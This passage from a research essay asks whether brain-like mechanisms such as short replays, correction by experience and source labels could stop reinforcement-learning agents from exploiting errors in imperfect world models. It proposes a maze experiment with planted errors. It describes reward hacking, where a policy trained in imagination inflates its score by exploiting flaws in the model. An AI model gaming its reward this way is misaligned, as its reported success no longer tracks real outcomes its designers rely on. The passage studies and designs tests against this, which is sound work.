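Of the six mechanisms, short simulations have the most direct evidence of protecting artificial agents, although the experiments combined them with an ensemble. Correction by experience has some support. For the other four, researchers either measured something other than protection or found that the method was not enough.

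### Why protection might not transfer

Artificial agents may search a world model much more extensively than an animal does. Gao and colleagues' planner evaluates 9,000 action sequences to make a single plan, in 30 rounds of 300, using the best from each round to generate the next. A rat that replayed one path every second would need two and a half hours to replay that many.

The number of simulations is only part of the difference between animals and artificial agents, because sleep gives animals time for many more replays. Each update in an agent like Dreamer pushes the policy towards actions that the model predicts will be rewarded. Much of an animal's replay may be random, familiar or unrelated to its next choice, so it would be less likely to exploit the model's errors.

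A filter that works well for an animal could fail for an agent that runs far more simulations. Suppose one simulation in a thousand uses a false door, and a filter blocks 99% of the lessons from those simulations. An animal that ran 1,000 simulations would have about a 1% chance of learning a false lesson, while an agent that ran 100 million would learn roughly 1,000 false lessons.

Limiting the agent to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety either. Under mild conditions, any such list has some imperfect reward function that avoids reward hacking, meaning that it never reverses the true order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that these conditions do not guarantee an imperfect world model with the same property. Having fewer policies can still reduce the risk, but how much depends on which ones remain.

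Another difference is that animals have to keep returning to the real environment to find food, whereas an agent like Dreamer 4 cannot use it to correct its model during training, when its policy is changing most. Agents such as WoVR do return to the real environment, so this objection applies only to agents trained without that contact.

Animals also inherit constraints that evolution has shaped in real environments. A young animal does not have to learn from scratch which sensations signal injury, and a strong fear of heights could stop it from acting on a bad plan. Short replays might be safe enough only when combined with such constraints. Replays may also be short for an unrelated reason, such as the energy they require, in which case any protection is a side effect.

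Designers have reasons to remove limits that evolution left in place. If a weak search misses good routes, they will try to improve it, as Gao and colleagues did. Their method guides the search towards demonstrated behaviour, which may keep it near accurate parts of the model. A method that only searched more would give the agent more chances to find an error in the model.

### Could agents develop the same solutions?

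Animals and artificial agents both have to learn from limited experience and decide when simulation is worth the time. If the problems are alike, training might produce similar solutions without anyone copying the brain. For example, Jensen and colleagues' network learned when to pause for a rollout.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) offer more evidence for this in *Brain-like Replay Naturally Emerges in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their agent, one network represents the hippocampus and learns to predict locations and rewards, and another represents the prefrontal cortex and chooses actions. The two can exchange signals for a few steps whenever the agent receives a reward. The researchers trained the second network and the connection between them to earn more reward, without specifying what the signals should contain.

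The agent had to visit a checkpoint on a 5 by 5 grid before going to a goal. After training, activity in the hippocampal network during these pauses tended to move between neighbouring places, much like replay. When the researchers moved the checkpoint, the agent increasingly replayed the direct route to the new location. Igata and colleagues had found the same change in rats.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the activity was useful. The agent earned less reward when they replaced the signals from the hippocampal network with noise or zeros, and replacing more steps reduced the reward further. Replacing the signals that travelled in the opposite direction had no effect.

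However, the researchers had built in much of the arrangement by separating the two networks, training the hippocampal one to predict locations, and opening the connection only at rewards. Shuffling the order of the signals also reduced performance only slightly, so the agent may have used them as separate pieces of information rather than as a path. During the tests, the signals changed the networks' activity but not their connections, as with the rollouts in Jensen and colleagues' network.

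The experiment shows that training can produce useful activity resembling replay, but not that training protects an agent from a wrong world model. The researchers did not plant errors in the model to test whether the agent learned to resist them.

Whether protection could emerge also depends on what training rewards. The agent learned from rewards in the actual grid, so relying on bad predictions would have reduced its reward. By contrast, when a policy trains only inside a fixed world model, exploiting the model's errors raises its score. Agents that face the same problems as animals could therefore develop similar protections if real outcomes shape them too, but there is little reason to expect this from training in imagination alone.

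### A test with a deliberately flawed model

A better test would be to give several agents the same wrong world model and see which mechanisms limit the damage. A maze would be a good place to start, because researchers could calculate the true return of every policy. They could plant three kinds of error in the model: a locked door that it treats as open, a shortcut that it leaves out, and a corner where it predicts too much reward.

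The experiment should test each error in two versions. In the first, an ensemble's models disagree about it. In the second, they all make the same mistake because they trained on recordings from before someone locked the door or opened the shortcut, or on the same incorrect reward labels. An uncertainty penalty should help with the false door in the first version but fail in the second. The experiment would then show whether a brain-inspired mechanism adds anything to existing protections.

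All agents would get the same number of simulated steps and policy updates, so an agent with shorter rollouts would run more rollouts. One agent would have no protective mechanism, and each of the others would have a single one. Researchers could test combinations later, since some mechanisms may work only together.

Some mechanisms need their own controls. If an agent makes 1,000 real moves while correcting its model, a control agent should make the same number but use them only to train its policy. This would separate the benefit of repairing the model from that of extra experience. A test of arbitration should compare a habit system that learns from real experience with one that learns from the flawed simulations. If only the first helps, the protection comes from independent evidence, not from switching between systems.

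Researchers would record predicted and actual return throughout training. If the agent were exploiting the model, predicted return would rise while actual return stalled or fell. Researchers could also count how many pairs of trained policies the model ranks in the wrong order.

The gap between the two returns is not enough to judge a mechanism. An agent that never leaves the start box might correctly predict a return of zero, but it would be useless. Each mechanism should therefore also be tested with an accurate model, to measure how much reward the agent loses when it doesn't need the protection.

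A mechanism might also seem to protect an agent when it only slows training. Suppose an unprotected agent ends with a predicted return of 20 and an actual return of 2, while a protected agent ends with 12 and 9. If the unprotected agent also had an actual return of 9 when its predicted return first reached 12, stopping its training at that point would have worked just as well. If its actual return was only 5 at that point, the mechanism did more than slow training.

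The same problem affects source labels and selective consolidation, because both reduce how much the agent learns from simulation. As controls, one agent could learn more slowly from all its data, and another could reject the same number of simulated lessons at random. Researchers should also fix the strength of every mechanism before they see any actual returns, so they do not tune the protection on the real maze.

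The mechanisms should fail in different situations. Experience should correct the model's error about the locked door but may never reveal the shortcut missing from the model, as in Sutton's mazes. Short simulations should help most when the false door is far from the agent's stored experience. If every model in the ensemble contains the false door and the agent can't return to the maze, the mechanisms most likely to help are those that keep the agent close to routes that have worked before. Even these will fail if one of those routes went through the door.
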